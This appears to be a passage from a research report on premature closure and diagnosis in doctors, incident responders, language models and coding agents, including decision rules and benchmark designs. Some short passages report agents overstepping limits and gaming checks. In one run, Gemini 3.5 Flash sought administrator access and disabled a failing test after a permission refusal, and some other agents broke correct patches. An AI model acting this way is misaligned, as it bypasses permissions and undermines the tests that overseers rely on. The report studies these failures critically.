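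*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) measured what doctors already knew instead of teaching them. Among 62 Dutch residents, those who knew more of the distinguishing findings gave the suggested wrong diagnosis in an average of 0.35 out of four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. Both groups took about 80 seconds per case, so the better-informed residents didn't succeed by thinking longer. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers could not assign knowledge at random. Bias doesn't always make people hurry. Al Essa's students read faster after an early misleading clue, but both groups of residents spent about four seconds longer on cases resembling a disease they had just seen.

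These two studies support knowledge more strongly than the others support awareness or reflection alone. But both used written cases, and several researchers worked on both. The Brazilian training also included reflection and feedback, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

Checklists could combine reflection with knowledge supplied when the doctor needs it. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) propose general checklists that make doctors pause and reflect, and specific ones that remind them of dangerous diseases they must not miss. Their article doesn't test whether these checklists reduce errors.

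### Language models given clinical cases

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. In each of three rounds, a model could request clinical information, one item at a time, before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent overall. On average, models obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, where some requested just one or two items. Models that obtained more information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69), but this may be because stronger models are better at both asking and diagnosing.

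Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring, but their study gives better evidence that models request too little information than that they stick to a first diagnosis. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6 percent) were still not fully right in the last round. That round required more precise answers, though, and 156 of the 307 diagnoses that began fully correct also lost marks by the end. Most of these 156 still named the right broad disease but lacked details such as the genetic subtype. In one case, models did the opposite of anchoring by correctly changing their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to the leukaemia it had developed into, yet they received only partial credit. The researchers also examined 1,008 samples of the models' reasoning and found biases or process errors in only 8.8 percent.

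In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use "premature closure" more broadly, to mean committing to an answer without enough information. They removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option in 55 to 81 percent of cases. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70 to 48 percent. With this prompt, four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary questions, but Grok 3 lost more. All five models now have successors.

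In open-ended conversations, the same models responded to signs of danger more than to missing information. They gave an inappropriately specific answer 73 to 96 percent of the time when a question lacked important context but seemed harmless, and 5 to 36 percent of the time when it lacked context but included urgent symptoms. Neither test measures anchoring, because the models didn't form an early diagnosis and then receive evidence against it.

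*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes two faults that can make a model answer too soon. The model may be too confident in a wrong diagnosis, or it may have little confidence but answer anyway because it is biased towards responding. Better estimates of certainty would address the first fault but not necessarily the second. The distinction also applies to the coding agents that recognised a bug was gone but still edited the code, since greater confidence in that finding might not have stopped them.

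### What carries over to software agents?

The brain tumour case applies most directly to agents. An agent can also mistake a fix that helps for proof of its diagnosis, or state an early guess as fact when it summarises its work. The Brazilian exercise resembles the table of checks for the broken checkout page, because both rely on knowing what would distinguish one cause from another.

Coding agents can run the same failing program hundreds of times, undo a change and test another explanation on a fresh copy. A doctor can't undo a course of steroids to see what would have happened without it. When tests are this easy to repeat, committing early to one cause is harder to justify, though some faults are difficult to reproduce. An agent repairing a live service is closer to the doctor's position. In both fields, the right time to act also depends on how much harm waiting would do.

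Researchers can show an agent every version of the same case, which Al Essa's team couldn't do with students because a student would remember the case. A model can start each run without any memory of the last, so researchers can save the exact state of an investigation and replay it many times, changing only whether a misleading log message appears early or late. If the agent weighed evidence as Norman describes, the timing would make no difference.

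A difference would still need careful interpretation, because the position of a message could matter even if the agent never settled on a cause. Braitsch and colleagues note that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context. Measuring reading time wouldn't resolve this, since a model processes whatever text the harness sends it. A closer counterpart to the students' faster reading would be the agent running fewer checks that distinguish between possible causes after it sees the misleading message.

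## When is it right to act before the cause is known?

It is right to act before knowing the cause when a mistake would, on average, do less harm than waiting to find the cause. This is often true during an outage, because users suffer for every minute of investigation and responders can easily reverse some remedies. It is much less often true when the action destroys something.

### Stopping the harm first

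Google tells its engineers that their first job in a major outage is to make the system work as well as it can, even though engineers tend to look for the root cause first. They might send traffic away from a broken cluster, drop requests so that an overload doesn't spread, or switch off some subsystems to lighten the load. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system can be better than letting it run. Google compares this to flight training, where novice pilots learn to keep the plane in the air before they troubleshoot.

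A fault that affects one user and has a workaround doesn't justify emergency measures. Google also wants responders to save evidence such as logs while they mitigate, so that they can find the cause afterwards.

Mace argues that mitigation should come first because teams find it very hard to shorten the search for a cause but can build general remedies in advance. She calls these remedies generic mitigations, and their main feature is that responders can use them without fully understanding the outage. Besides rollbacks, her examples include adding capacity, blocking a troublesome user or query, and moving traffic to another location (draining).

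Responders still need to do some diagnosis. If a new release is causing errors in one location, draining traffic from that location may help for only half an hour, until the same release reaches the next one. Mace's responder has to recognise the kind of failure, such as a bad release, but doesn't have to find the line of code at fault.

A mitigation can also do more damage than the outage. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a 15-minute global YouTube outage in 2016. Responders tried load shedding, which means deliberately turning away some traffic. It didn't end the outage, and it set off a cascading failure, in which trouble in one component spreads to others. Google also recommends load shedding as one way to prevent cascades, so the same action can help in one incident and harm in another. Walcer and colleagues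 conclude that responders should take bigger risks only in more severe outages.

*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how people handled real incidents, found that responders applied most mitigations with little testing because the situation was urgent, and that some mitigations unexpectedly made matters worse. In one exception, a partial outage, the responders tried their plan outside the live system and waited for a quiet period. The delay was less harmful because part of the service was still working.

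Google now applies similar limits to its own operations agents, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. When an alert fires, read-only agents have about two minutes to gather evidence such as logs, recent changes and similar past incidents. Another agent, AI Operator, investigates further and chooses a mitigation. A separate control program predicts the effect with a dry run and checks the current risk, since draining traffic from a location may be safe at most times but dangerous at peak load. AI Operator can act alone in minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. After acting, it waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.

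### Why rollback suits this approach and deletion does not

In an account of one of its incidents, Google Cloud calls the rollback a reliability engineer's "fire extinguisher". A rollback works on many faults because responders need to suspect only the release, not a particular change within it. If it doesn't help, they can usually reinstall the newer version. Engineers can also shift traffic to other clusters, which keeps users served and leaves the broken cluster in place for them to examine.

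*CoAgent* (2026) points out that a database cannot be reconstructed from the command that deleted it. Its system therefore makes each tool save what a reversal would need before it acts. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and contents. A saved copy cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the system classes those actions as unrecoverable and delays them until other agents' conflicting work is settled.

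An undo command alone doesn't make an action safe. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists what is needed to credibly call an action reversible: the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for any work done since, and no irreversible effects outside the system. The PocketOS deletion didn't meet these conditions, because the founder had no recent backup he could restore himself.

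Rollbacks can fail this test too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI tools produce changes in rapid succession, returning to the last good version may also remove dozens of unrelated changes, including security patches. They recommend feature flags, switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) tries to put numbers on these differences. It scores types of action from 0 to 1 by how easily an operator can undo them, based on 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90, shifting traffic 0.30 and restarting 0.10. A formula combines this score, r, with the action's blast radius, B, which measures how much of the system the action could affect:

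rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

Here Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. By default, the agent acts alone if the confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. If shifting traffic has the largest blast radius, its confidence is only 0.30 and a person must decide. If its blast radius is half of Bₘₐₓ, its confidence is 0.65 and the agent can proceed. Thirty cases can support only rough scores, but the low score for shifting traffic is a useful warning, because moving traffic is safe only if the destination can handle it.

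### Responders who settle too early, and responders who never settle

Time pressure can cause premature closure, which the previous section described in doctors, but it can also cause the opposite. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analysed how 39 trainee anaesthetists handled a simulated emergency. The patient needed urgent surgery for appendicitis, and her oxygen level was falling because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Other explanations, such as an asthma attack or a collapsed lung, seemed plausible, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them, and treating those conditions brought no lasting improvement.

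The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour:

| Pattern | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered (average) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Fixated doctors quickly chose a plausible but wrong diagnosis and returned to it an average of ten times, often repeating the same treatment step. The largest group, the "vagabonds", jumped from one diagnosis to another without doing enough to rule any of them out. They considered more possibilities than the successful doctors, so more ideas would not have helped them. The adaptive doctors took more steps to follow up each diagnosis. Many such steps both treat the patient and test the diagnosis. For example, passing something down the breathing tube shows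 whether the tube is blocked. But the researchers defined the groups partly by this behaviour, so the table can't prove that taking more steps led to success.

*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009) explores the question with a computer simulation of a doctor who does three things at once: acts, which produces new evidence; interprets that evidence; and develops alternative diagnoses. The more plausible the current diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence. When this effect is strong, the doctor stays with the first diagnosis even though it is wrong. When it is weak, the doctor drops even the correct diagnosis before enough evidence has arrived to support it. When it is moderate, the doctor keeps each diagnosis long enough to test it but can still drop it if it is wrong, so some confirmation bias helps.

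Acting faster can also help. One experiment simulated a doctor who tended to abandon diagnoses too soon, and varied the time each action took from 1 to 16 minutes. The faster versions got evidence soon enough to keep the correct diagnosis, while the slower ones moved on to another.

These results depend on the simulation's generous assumption that actions always produce evidence that supports a correct diagnosis and contradicts a wrong one. Real treatments can mislead, as the steroids did in the brain tumour case. The three simulated processes also leave out any harm from a wrong treatment. The case for acting to learn is therefore strongest when results are quick and reliable and mistakes do little harm. Morrison and colleagues add that other versions of their simulation could produce the same behaviour, and that 39 doctors are too few to tell which version is right.

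Engineers also learn by acting. Google describes two ways to test a hypothesis. Engineers can compare it with what the system is already doing, or they can "treat" the system, which means making a controlled change and watching the result. Treating can disturb later tests. For example, giving a program more processors may speed it up but also make timing faults more likely. Google therefore advises engineers to record each change so that they can return the system to its earlier state.

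In the checkout example, pausing the price migration would limit the damage and test whether the migration was causing the blank prices. If no new blank prices appeared when the next hourly batch was due, the migration would be a more likely cause. If they kept appearing, the team could look for another cause.

### A rule for choosing between checking and acting

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. Suppose a responder has a leading explanation with probability p of being right. Acting on it solves the problem if it is right and causes a loss L if it is wrong. L includes the time before anyone notices the mistake and the cost of undoing it. A decisive check costs c and always reveals the right action. The expected losses are then:

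acting now: (1 − p) × L

checking first: c

Checking first is better when (1 − p)L is greater than c. Both costs need the same unit, such as minutes of outage.

For example, suppose the responder is 70 percent sure of the cause and a decisive check takes 5 minutes. If a wrong action wastes 60 minutes, acting at once loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the responder should check. If a wrong action wastes only 10 minutes, acting at once loses 3 minutes on average and is the better choice. The two options lose the same amount of time on average when a wrong action wastes about 17 minutes.

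Few checks are perfect. Suppose there are two possible causes and the check identifies the true one 90 percent of the time. A responder who follows its result always spends the 5 minutes and still takes the wrong action 10 percent of the time. If e is the check's error rate, the expected loss from checking first becomes c + eL.

| Cost of a wrong action | Act now | Check that is always right | Check that is right 90% of the time |
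|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 + 6 = 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 + 1 = 6 minutes |

The best choices don't change here, but the less reliable check saves less, and it may save nothing for a responder who is already confident. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a cause would still think it about 68 percent likely after a contrary result from this check. They would take the same action either way, so the check wouldn't help even if it took no time.

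The calculation also shows why generic mitigations are so useful. It depends on the probability that the action will work, which can be much higher than the probability that any one diagnosis is correct. Suppose the latest release contains three suspicious changes, each with a 30 percent chance of being the cause. Reverting just one will probably fail, but rolling back the whole release has a 90 percent chance of working. If a failed attempt wastes 10 minutes, acting without a 5-minute check loses an average of 7 minutes when the responder reverts one change, but only 1 minute when they roll back the release. A generic mitigation is one way that agents in SREGym could restore a service after submitting a wrong diagnosis.

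The loss L from a wrong deletion can be so large that even a confident responder should check first. If it would destroy two days (2,880 minutes) of work, a responder who is 99 percent sure still faces an average loss of 28.8 minutes, so a 5-minute check is clearly worthwhile.

Whether it is right to act before the cause is known can change during an incident. Before mitigation, users have to wait while engineers check the cause. Once a rollback has restored the service, the same check takes only the engineers' time, so there is much less reason to skip it before attempting a permanent repair.

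For a coding agent, the serious mistake is usually submitting a wrong patch, because a trial edit in a private copy is easy to discard. The agent can reasonably try an edit early if a test will show whether the idea behind it was right. Reloading the checkout page would not have been such a test, because the guard stops the crash whether or not the idea is right.

To use the rule, an agent needs a realistic estimate of p. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a similar choice in a game where one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box or commit to a guess, but each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount γ, such as 0.9. The best policy is to commit once the probability that one box holds the prize exceeds γ. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this policy when given the probabilities.

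Estimating the probabilities was harder. On questions about obscure facts, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting its answers with data from earlier questions reduced the gap to about 3 points. An agent with poor estimates can apply the rule correctly and still make a bad choice. If a mistake would waste 60 minutes and the agent reports 95 percent confidence when 70 percent would be accurate, it will expect to lose 3 minutes on average instead of 18, and will skip a 5-minute check that it should have run.

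### Thresholds for testing and treatment

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) gave doctors a formal version of this rule in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result determines whether to treat. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

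The calculation for responders leads to the same structure. Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and p is the probability that A is right. Choosing A loses (1 − p)L on average, and choosing B loses pL. A perfect check is worth its cost only when both losses exceed c:

c / L < p < 1 − c / L

If a perfect check takes 5 minutes and a mistake wastes 60, the responder should check when p is between about 8 and 92 percent. If the check is right only 90 percent of the time, the range narrows to about 18 to 82 percent. If a mistake wastes only 10 minutes, both limits for the perfect check meet at 50 percent, so checking is never better than choosing the likelier action.

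Treating a healthy person and failing to treat a sick one do different amounts of harm. So the probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and the probability above which the doctor should treat need not be equally far from 50 percent. The same applies to rolling back a release. An unnecessary rollback may waste a few minutes, while leaving a bad release in place may prolong the outage for hours. In that case, the responder should roll back even if the release is probably not to blame.

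### When trying a repair beats paying for a test

A separate test may be unnecessary if trying a repair gives the same information. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) examined this with 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and a hidden rule determines which combinations of four on-off settings each stage accepts. The program controlling the device starts with a faulty version of the rule and a few observations. Several corrected rules fit those observations, and each is a possible repair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one repair for each stage, and 16 of the 48 were completely correct.

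For each job, the controller can try one of four routes through the device or pay 8 units for a backup that always works. If a route fails, it must pay for the backup as well. It can also buy tests, which it values as follows:

value of a test = expected cost without it − expected cost with it − price of the test

Hwang and Won show that a test has no value, even before counting the resources it uses, if the same route would be best whatever the result. This report's opening test for premature fixing uses the same principle.

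How much testing helped depended heavily on its cost. When the controller treated each of 1,536 jobs separately and gave half its initial weight to GPT-6 Astra's proposal, tests that cost 0.25 units each reduced the total cost by 7.8 percent. At 1 unit per test, the saving almost vanished, and at 4 units the controller ran no tests. It also ran none when the cost of each test included resetting and preparing the device.

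In another experiment, the controller did 64 jobs in a row on each device and learned from every success and failure. The table shows the total cost with and without tests, including the cost of resetting and preparing the device.

| How the controller weighted the possible rules | No tests | Four tests per device |
|---|---|---|
| Half the initial weight on the AI's proposal | 8,500.25 | 8,069.25 |
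| Equal weight on every rule that fitted | 7,959.50 | 7,977.75 |

Tests helped the controller that favoured the AI's proposal, but the controller that did not favour it did even better without tests. It used the backup for 571 jobs instead of 741, so it tried more routes and saw more results. Its ordinary work exposed 30 of the AI's 32 wrong rules, compared with 16 for the controller that favoured the AI and ran no tests. Favouring a wrong rule led that controller to avoid some attempts that would have revealed the mistake.

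The controller that kept several explanations open had only a 1.4 percent lower cost without tests than the controller that favoured the AI's proposal had with them, and the range of uncertainty includes no difference. Adding tests chosen in a different way lowered the first controller's cost slightly further, to 7,920.5. The clearer result is that the first controller had the lower cost when neither used tests.

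The simulation also limited the harm from mistakes. A failed route used at most 4 units before the backup completed the job, and no attempt could damage the device. Trying a repair is much less attractive on a live system with no reliable backup.

### Investigating for too long

Agents can also spend too long checking. Cim and colleagues counted the steps agents took after reaching a correct patch, a number they call termination lag. In successful runs in their main experiments, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps came after the patch was correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and worked for another 10 steps. In the settings where the researchers broke down this extra work, tests and other verification made up 48 to 63 percent of it. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a faulty one.

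Some of this work was useful. The agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so they had to check whether a patch worked. Checking also helps an agent that has written a wrong patch, and many first edits were wrong. The lag is therefore the most an agent could save by stopping at the ideal moment, and any real agent could expect to save less.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, give clearer evidence because they mark the step at which an agent has learned enough to stop. They added obstacles to otherwise solvable repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent can't edit, and tested eight models. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence to see this in 98.6 percent of runs, but they still used all 80 steps they were allowed in about a third.

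In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 that it lacked permission for its edit. The system had refused the edit and an attempt to change the permissions, and the agent had seen that an administrator owned the folder. It still retried the edit, sought administrator access and disabled the failing test. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, but it also caused a few agents to give up on problems that would have cleared on a retry.

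Longer investigations don't reliably produce better diagnoses. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven language models ran experiments to diagnose faults in networks of genes. The models' averages ranged from 7.4 to 24.1 experiments per session. When a model ran more experiments than usual, its diagnoses were not consistently more accurate. Extra time may not help with repairs either. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps made little difference to an agent without guidance about the project. The extra steps rarely did harm, as the agent had spoiled a correct patch in just 2 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with the smaller budget.

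Reviewing the same evidence again can do more harm than good. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent submitted a patch and then reviewed it up to three times, reading the code, running tests and making revisions. This method had the lowest accuracy and the highest cost of those compared, because the agent kept returning to its wrong first guess.

A single well-chosen test can be more useful than a lot of reading. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a bug in schemars, a Rust library. In five failed attempts to fix it, the agent made a one-line edit and never tested it. On a new attempt, the agent again made an edit and went back to reading. The researchers' software then had it propose eight possible next actions. One of these ran the two relevant test suites, which provided the deciding evidence, and the attempt produced a working patch.

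Among passing patches, excessive investigation seems to be less common than carelessness. *AgentLens* (2026) classified 122 passing runs in which the agent had worked poorly. Only 5 involved excessive exploration, while in 42 the agent kept trying things until one worked, and in 19 it made a quick fix without checking it. These figures leave out failed runs, where too much exploration may be more common. Claude Code's failures on the Java bugs described earlier fit that pattern.

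Some developers now tell agents to investigate less before their first attempt. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives instructions that tell the agent to explore only as much as it needs to choose an edit, and to study the code more deeply only after a simple fix has failed. This is sensible when the agent works in a private copy and a good test will expose a wrong fix. On the checkout page, the simple fix would have passed its test, so the agent would never have studied the code more deeply.

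## How can a benchmark measure diagnosis separately from repair?

To measure diagnosis separately from repair, a benchmark must require the agent to state the cause of the fault, and must record what the agent had seen before it answered. Tests of the final patch do neither. Researchers have tried scoring the evidence agents collect, the code they find, the wording of their explanations and the resources their tests use. Any of these scores can mislead when used alone.

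### What a test of the patch misses

A patch can pass the tests after a wrong diagnosis, as the guard on the checkout page did. It can also fail after a correct diagnosis if the agent writes the repair badly. The hidden test in that example loaded the page with an empty price, so it would have rejected the proper repair, correcting the migration script, unless the agent also added a guard.

A pass may also depend on familiarity with the project. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changes how a project's code is presented at test time without changing what the code does. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and more than 80 percent of the extra ones were spent exploring and locating code, which suggests that agents had been relying on familiar features of the code. Some of the drop may have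 occurred because the altered projects were harder to read.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good repair. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* mentions a study by METR, a research organisation, in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that the automated check accepted.

### Scoring the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores both the agent's answer and the evidence behind it. The researchers planted faults in two applications on a real cluster, OnlineBoutique (a shop made of 11 services) and TrainTicket (a booking system made of 41). After a program confirmed that a fault caused the expected failure, they saved the system's responses to 12 kinds of diagnostic query. They discarded the 46 of 800 planned faults that didn't produce a stable failure, leaving 754 cases of 57 types.

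The agent chooses its queries and receives saved responses, so every agent investigates the same incident. The agent can't change the system. At the end, it picks the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of allowed labels, and it must get both right.

For each case, annotators also drew up an evidence graph. It lists the facts that an investigator needs to establish, called milestones, along with the queries that would reveal each one and the combinations that are sufficient. In one case, a currency service receives no traffic because its selector, the rule that picks which containers get requests, asks for a label that they lack. The milestones are:

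- M₁: no containers are attached to the service
- M₂: the selector requires the label "env=production"
- M₃: the containers don't have that label
- M₄: a configuration file shows both the selector and the containers' labels

complete evidence = M₁ and (M₄ or (M₂ and M₃))

For partial credit, "and" takes the average of its parts and "or" takes the highest. An agent that establishes only M₁ and M₂ gets:

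coverage = (1 + max(0, (1 + 0) / 2)) / 2 = 0.75

This agent might well name the right fault, but its evidence is incomplete because it never checked the containers' labels. A separate score measures whether the agent established the facts in a sensible order.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models. The table shows two that went wrong in opposite ways.

| Model and application | Right cause | Complete evidence | Right cause, incomplete evidence | Wrong cause, complete evidence |
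|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 40% | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 25% | 39% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct answers on OnlineBoutique, and more than two fifths on TrainTicket, lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B more often collected everything it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. In those cases, gathering more evidence would help GPT-5 but not Qwen3-14B, and a score for the final answer alone doesn't distinguish the two problems.

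The harness also affected evidence collection. Two harnesses running the same model, GLM-5.1, each found the right cause in 84 percent of OnlineBoutique cases, but one collected complete evidence in 68 percent of them and the other in 81 percent.

An incomplete score could mean that the annotators had overlooked a valid line of investigation. To check, the researchers read 100 runs in which three models named the right cause with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling log message or event without tracing it to the faulty setting. In 22, the evidence still fitted other causes and the agent guessed. Only 5 established the cause in a valid way that the graph didn't include.

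Wang and colleagues require the agent to see the faulty setting or code directly, because they think an engineer should verify it before changing it. Sometimes that check would probably not have changed the repair, so the figures of 33 and 29 percent aren't rates of premature diagnosis. In one TrainTicket case, the agent found that a service couldn't reach its MySQL database on port 34001 and correctly blamed the port, but never looked up which port the database was using. It was using 3306, MySQL's standard port, so a guess would probably have been right.

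The check mattered more in another case. A service's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000, and the agent blamed a delay in the code without opening it. The diagnosis was correct, but a slow network can produce similar symptoms and needs a different repair.

Evidence scoring can also be too generous. An agent gets credit for a fact when a query returns it, whether or not the agent notices it. Extra queries don't reduce the evidence score, so an agent could do well by querying everything. Wang and colleagues separately report the share of queries that were useful, which would be low for such an agent.

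### Scoring the search

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops the agent before it attempts a repair. The agent reads a bug report, explores the project and returns up to five passages of code, most relevant first. The benchmark has 848 tasks from 203 projects in ten programming languages.

The reference answer comes from other agents. For every task, at least two runs by strong models had already fixed the bug. The researchers took the lines that all the successful runs had read, had a language model add passages it judged essential, and checked the result by hand. The benchmark's scores include:

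precision = relevant lines returned / all lines returned

recall = relevant lines returned / all relevant lines

Running on GPT-5.4, five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, reached 64 to 68 percent of the relevant files but only 14 to 19 percent of the relevant lines. The Decoder concludes that agents should filter less and read more.

Recall can be low even when an agent finds the fault, because the reference contains 1,578 lines per task on average, most of them background, and the agents could return only five passages. In one task, a function in the scikit-learn library multiplied two integers whose product was too large to store. The reference had 26 lines, 21 in or around that function and 5 in a test. Codex returned a short passage around the faulty line, plus the test, and had a recall of 13/26, or 50 percent. A research system called CoSIL returned the entire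 source file and had a recall of 21/26, or 81 percent, though it had done less to narrow down the fault.

To test whether the scores predict repairs, Zhang and colleagues gave a repair agent the passages each system had selected and hid the rest of the project. On 150 tasks, the agent fixed 59.7 percent of the bugs with the reference passages, 41 to 50 percent with those from the general agents and 4.7 percent with random ones. With CoSIL's broad selections it fixed 59.3 percent, almost as many as with the reference passages, so returning whole files can help an agent repair a bug even when it is a poor diagnosis.

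The best predictor of the repair rate was the share of returned lines that successful runs had also read, with a correlation of 0.95. But the comparison included random passages and the reference itself, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the researchers compared only the systems' rankings. One system, OrcaLoca, found 13 percent of the relevant files across the benchmark, yet its passages led to repairs in 45.3 percent of the 150 tasks.

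Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the reference the repair agent could see. On easier tasks, repairs were rare when it saw half of the relevant passages or fewer, and much more common when it saw three quarters. But it did better with no code than with a quarter of the relevant passages. They suspect that it remembered some of the fixes. If so, that is another reason not to treat a pass as proof of understanding.

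Search scoring measures whether an agent reached useful code, but the agent never states what is wrong with it. DistDebug-Bench comes closer to testing diagnosis because its agents must name the responsible blocks. References taken from successful runs also omit any useful check that all of those runs skipped. *AgentLens*, which scores how an agent worked by comparing its run with several passing ones, has the same weakness.

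### Scoring the wording

A benchmark that asks for a written explanation needs a way to mark it. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. A model reads each incident's title and a summary stripped of any mention of the cause, then writes an explanation of the cause. A program compares this text with the engineers' explanation and produces four scores. Three count shared words or phrases, and the fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare meanings.

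In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to their support requests. Google's engineers had traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer scored highly because it described the upload failure correctly, even though it blamed "an issue with the backend service, API, or database". Tran and colleagues explain that engineers tend to write "A due to B", where A is what users saw and B is the cause. A model can therefore match much of the reference text by copying A from the summary, even if it gets B wrong.

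The researchers then checked 375 predicted causes by hand, 125 from each of three models. Only 99, or 26.4 percent, were correct, and 7 of those were precise. On the benchmark's five sets of reports, the same models' average BERTScores were all between 79 and 82 out of 100. A reader who saw only those scores, which aren't percentages of correct answers, would have little idea that most of the causes were wrong.

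The 26.4 percent doesn't measure investigation either. The models couldn't query anything, and a summary may not contain enough information to identify the cause.

Tran and colleagues decided against using a language model as a judge because such judges can favour their own answers and score inconsistently. Their concern is reasonable, but a judge can work well when given specific questions. SREGym's judge answers nine yes-or-no questions, and its judgments closely matched an expert's.

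### Charging for tests

An agent that orders every possible test may find the cause without investigating well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) discourages this by putting a price on each medical test. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. A doctor or model starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis.

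A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals only what the investigator requests. In early trials, it replied "not available" when a test wasn't in the published case, but that reply hinted that the investigator was pursuing the wrong explanation. For such tests, it now makes up a result that fits the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged 8 as potentially problematic.

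A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct because, at that grade, the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The model's grades agreed well with doctors' grades, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.87 on two sets of diagnoses. Each visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions, and test prices come from a US health system's price list.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
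|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |

MAI-DxO, the researchers' own harness, has one model play five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one that questions expensive tests. With a budget, o3 was about as accurate in this harness as on its own, at less than a third of the cost, a difference that would not show up in a benchmark that recorded only accuracy.

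In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the harness, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A targeted test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

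The doctors' low score is weak evidence of how well they diagnose in ordinary practice. They were generalists facing cases chosen for their difficulty, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the models' figures cover all 304.

Prices can mislead too. They leave out much of a test's risk, pain and delay, and a cheap wrong diagnosis looks economical unless the benchmark reports accuracy beside cost. Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients was healthy, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

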